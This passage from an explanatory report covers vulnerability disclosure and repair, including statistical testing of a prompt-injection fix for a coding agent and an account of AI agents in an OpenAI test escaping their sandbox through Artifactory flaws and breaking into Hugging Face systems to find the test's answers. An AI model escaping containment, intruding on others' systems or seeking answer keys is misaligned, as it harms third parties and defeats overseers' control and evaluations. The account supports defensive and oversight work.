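A supplier that runs the software itself can fix it for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Customers don't have to install anything, but they also can't inspect the fix or go back to the old version if the new one breaks their work. They may still need to investigate whether someone took their data before the fix, so the supplier should announce the flaw and say how long it lasted.

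Installed software stays vulnerable on each machine until someone updates it, unless it updates itself. Most coding agents combine installed and hosted software, with a harness on the user's laptop and a model on a company's servers. If the model's developer trains it to ignore planted requests for Tern's forbidden file, Tern's users benefit without installing anything, unless they have pinned an older model. The flaw in the viewer remains until they update Tern, and another attack on the model could still exploit the flaw.

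### Testing a fix for a flaw that succeeds only sometimes

Tern's maker can test the repaired viewer without the model by sending it forbidden paths directly and checking that it rejects each one. The maker can run the same test before every later release.

The model requested the forbidden file in only 15% of sessions, so testing its part of the fix takes repeated trials. Suppose the developer supplies a new model and a tester runs the original attack 300 times without a success. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

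$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The last column below shows what an attacker with 100 attempts could still achieve if the true rate equaled the bound.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
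|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A single success in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. The tester should choose the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound too low.

The calculation assumes independent trials. Each one should start in a new session with the same model, settings and permissions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, 300 repetitions provide little more information than one. Similarly, if the tester tries 30 wordings ten times each, and each wording either always works or always fails, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is nearly 10%.

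Even with independent trials, the bound covers only the attacks that the tester tried. Suppose the new model has learned to ignore the reported sentence but obeys a paraphrase of it half the time. All 300 trials of the original sentence could fail, yet an attacker who found the paraphrase would need about two attempts. Running the original 3,000 times would tighten the bound for that sentence but would not test the paraphrase. CAISI's new attacks on AgentDojo had exposed the same weakness in a fixed set of attacks.

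Testers should spend part of their effort on new attacks, written by people who know about the fix and are trying to defeat it. If any of these attacks succeeds, the fix is inadequate, but their failure can't be used to calculate a limit on what a more skilled attacker would achieve. The developer also has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

### OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents left the test sandbox through a flaw in a package service that they had permission to use. The service was OpenAI's own installation of Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and distributing software packages. The agents then broke into systems at Hugging Face in search of the test's answers.

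OpenAI now had to report the flaws to JFrog and explain the break-in to Hugging Face and the public, while JFrog had to warn other Artifactory customers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and the advisories from JFrog, which assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; staff trace the activity to a test and decide not to stop it |
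| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of the package service, and they take it offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI starts a rebuilt service and reports the first flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident, without knowing that OpenAI's agents caused it |
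| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 27 July | JFrog publishes 13 CVEs and tells customers who run their own copies to upgrade |
| 28 July | OpenAI names Artifactory publicly |
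| 12 August | JFrog publishes 25 more Artifactory CVEs |

OpenAI promptly reported the first flaw, a day after discovering the takeover. But it had repaired its own installation by blocking the functions the agents had misused, and it restarted the tests before establishing whether the service had other flaws. Two days after the rebuild, the agents found another way out.

OpenAI missed earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before the June alert. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were exchanging messages through the package service.

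Under its new plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also specifying who may stop a test and who approves restarting it. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

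That estimate is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. The rule about pausing addresses this failure more directly than better detection does, because on 27 June it would have required staff to stop the test unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

### What the companies told the public

The first statement from OpenAI (2026) did not name the package service and said the supplier was still working on a patch. Withholding the name was reasonable, since naming Artifactory would have directed attackers to installations that their owners couldn't yet patch. The statement was less candid about OpenAI's own conduct, saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally but omitting the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

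The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's account sceptically because it was preliminary and self-reported, and because such disclosures also advertise what a model can do. The August report is still self-reported, but it partly answers this criticism. It describes OpenAI's mistakes in some detail, which makes it less useful as advertising, and the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the main findings.

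JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presented the repair as a success. The post acknowledged that OpenAI's models had exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, but it did not say which of the 13 CVEs they had used. Press coverage criticised the omission, since customers cannot judge their risk without knowing the conditions for an attack. JFrog declined to provide those details when a reporter asked.

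JFrog's best defence is that technical details help attackers while customers are still upgrading, but it could have marked the CVEs that the agents had used without explaining how. This would have helped with CVE-2026-66384, which JFrog published on 12 August with a medium severity rating. OpenAI then reported that its agents had exploited the flaw, and CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities the next day, 27 August. For those 15 days, customers who dealt with the most severe flaws first had little reason to hurry. Upgrading to the version released on 27 July would not have protected them, because the fix came in a later one.

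In an update on 5 August, JFrog said that OpenAI had been running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event, but did not say which event that was. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dates. OpenAI rebuilt the service within a day of the 5 July alert, but agents got out through another flaw on 8 July, and on 21 July OpenAI still described the patches as unfinished.

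JFrog was nevertheless quick by industry standards. One of the CVEs from 27 July, CVE-2026-65616, closely matches OpenAI's description of the flaw it reported on 6 July. If they are the same flaw, JFrog published its advisory 21 days after the report, compared with the usual deadlines of 45 or 90 days.

### What happened to installations that needed an upgrade

JFrog fixed its cloud service itself, while customers who ran their own copies had to install each update. On 28 August, JFrog disclosed another Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-82329, which could let an attacker gain administrator rights without logging in. *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026) reports that fixed versions for all six supported branches came out the same day. JFrog also described a settings change for customers who couldn't upgrade quickly.

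Attackers started exploiting the flaw three days later. *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they broke into a copy of Artifactory run by OpenInfra Europe, an organisation that supports open-source infrastructure software, that same day. OpenInfra Europe noticed only on 15 September, when a legitimate user couldn't get in. It then told everyone who had downloaded packages from that copy since 28 August to stop using them. Its delay in upgrading thus put people who had never installed Artifactory at risk.

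JFrog supports each minor version for 18 months, so some customers had no patch to install. Support for version 7.104 ended on 30 July, four weeks before the advisory. Bissett notes that JFrog hasn't said whether older versions contain the flaw. Customers running those versions therefore can't tell from the advisory whether they are exposed, and JFrog's only fix for them is to upgrade to a supported version.

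The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that CISA added two more Artifactory flaws to its catalogue on 11 September. JFrog had published one on 27 July and the other on 12 August.

### Counting the flaws that AI finds

AI models now find flaws in other people's software much faster than maintainers can repair them. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that an international forum of security teams had predicted 50,000 CVEs for 2026 and that the engineer Jerry Gamblin expected 70,135, up from 48,171 in 2025. By mid-November, recorded vulnerabilities for the year had passed 100,000, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and finds that attackers exploit about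 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed.

The total measures how many flaws people reported and catalogued. It doesn't show how many of them AI found or how many affect AI agents. It also doesn't show whether software has become less safe, because most of these flaws may have existed for years before anyone looked for them. Finding and repairing flaws makes software safer, but publishing them without a repair may make it less safe.

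Because the total has doubled, a steady 1.4% share means that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, from roughly 670 to 1,400 if the share applies to both years. The share includes only detected exploitation, and attackers may yet use flaws published last month. It also doesn't measure damage, since one exploited flaw in a package service can affect more people than a hundred in obscure programs.

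The meaning of "exploited" can vary as well. On the day CISA listed the Artifactory flaw, it also listed a Linux flaw that OpenAI's agents had used. SecurityWeek found no other reports of anyone exploiting the Linux flaw. CISA can therefore list a flaw because an AI model exploited it in a company's own test, although many readers take the list as a record of criminal attacks.

VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models had found in other organisations' software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the combined total had a recorded fix.

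The share of flaws that maintainers eventually fix could be higher than 4%, because repairs take time. Suppose a company sends 1,000 reports a month for five months, and maintainers fix every flaw exactly three months after its report. At the end of the five months, only 2,000 of the 5,000 flaws, or 40%, would be fixed, although nobody had missed a 90-day deadline. Anthropic's 4% is much lower, which suggests a real backlog, but a late surge of reports could explain part of the difference. The counts also don't show how many reports were duplicates or mistakes, how severe the flaws were, or how many repairs the ledger had yet to record.

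### The CVE Program's forum

On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum on flaws found using AI, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), some participants had seen the number of reports grow tenfold or more, and many described duplicates, false alarms and burnout. The forum's polls can't establish how common these problems are, because people chose whether to attend and the organisers treated the polling as a trial run.

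Participants disagreed about the quality of the reports. Several said obviously bad AI reports were disappearing, but invalid ones now looked professional and took longer to reject. Some reports referred to files or functions that did not exist. A team at the University of California, Irvine, is developing software that checks for these before a maintainer spends time on the report. Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker NVIDIA warned that models can exaggerate severity, and suggested having them assess each CVSS field separately instead of producing a score directly.

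Among the participants, researchers were generally more positive about automation than open-source maintainers, who tended to report little reduction in manual work. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. He argued that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. Skipping that debate suits a bank that updates its own software continuously, but a volunteer whose code runs inside thousands of other products has to make sure that a fix doesn't break them.

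Gamblin objected to talk of an apocalypse. He argued that CVE is a naming system and that a longer catalogue partly reflects more organisations looking for and reporting flaws. Another speaker, Robert Hansen, said that disclosures were growing much faster than exploitation. VulnCheck's steady 1.4% doesn't support him, because the exploited share should fall if disclosures grow faster. Hansen and VulnCheck may count different things as exploited or have examined different periods.

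### AI companies as CVE authorities

In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the agency that funds the CVE Program, called for AI companies to be better represented in the program. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find in other suppliers' products. The trial will end with a formal review to decide whether it continues.

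A participating company must supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. It should also propose a fix or workaround where feasible, unless the maintainer has said such proposals are unwelcome. The pilot's suggested questions for the company's model include whether users could protect themselves by changing a setting and whether the function should have been on by default. A good answer could let users protect themselves before new code is ready.

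The company must not assign an identifier if the supplier is a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company normally has to work with that one. It must tell any other supplier that they can choose a CNA. If no CNA has assigned an identifier and published the record after 72 hours, the company may do so itself.

This rule prevents an unresponsive supplier from keeping a flaw out of the catalogue. But three days is short for a volunteer who may be away for a long weekend. The 72 hours are best understood as a limit on how long the supplier can reserve the choice of CNA, not as a deadline for a repair. The pilot separately requires companies to follow a documented disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws, but not for low-severity ones, and to avoid exposing unpatched flaws unnecessarily. It doesn't state how this duty fits with the permission to publish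 after 72 hours.

### Publishing no faster than maintainers can repair

One argument for publishing sooner is that attackers can use AI to search the same code, so a flaw that one model has found may not stay secret for long. A warning also lets users isolate a product or switch off a function before a patch exists. But publication can help attackers too. They were exploiting the August Artifactory flaw three days after it was published, even though customers had a fix from the first day. If maintainers have no fix ready, publication helps attackers just as much, and users can do less in response.

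A deadline that works for one report can fail for a large batch. Suppose a maintainer can check and repair five flaws a week and an AI company sends 100 at once. After 90 days the maintainer will have dealt with about 64. If every report has the same 90-day deadline, the other 36 flaws will become public without a fix. With a 45-day deadline, 68 would. If the company sorts the reports by severity first, the unfixed flaws will be the less dangerous ones. If many of the reports are false alarms, the maintainer will repair even fewer real flaws before the deadline.

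The AI company can usually prevent this more easily than the maintainer can. It can remove duplicates, send the most serious reports first with tested patches, and start the disclosure deadline for the next group when the maintainer has capacity for it. It could also pay for engineers to check reports and fix flaws. Survey answers at the forum suggested that triage, the sorting and checking of reports, was the main bottleneck, and participants called for more investment in repair.

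Delaying publication is harder to justify once attackers are using a flaw, because secrecy then mainly keeps users from protecting themselves. The supplier should tell users at once which versions are affected and what they can switch off. When a fix is ready, the supplier should publish promptly and say whether anyone has exploited the flaw, so that customers with hundreds of waiting updates know which to install first.
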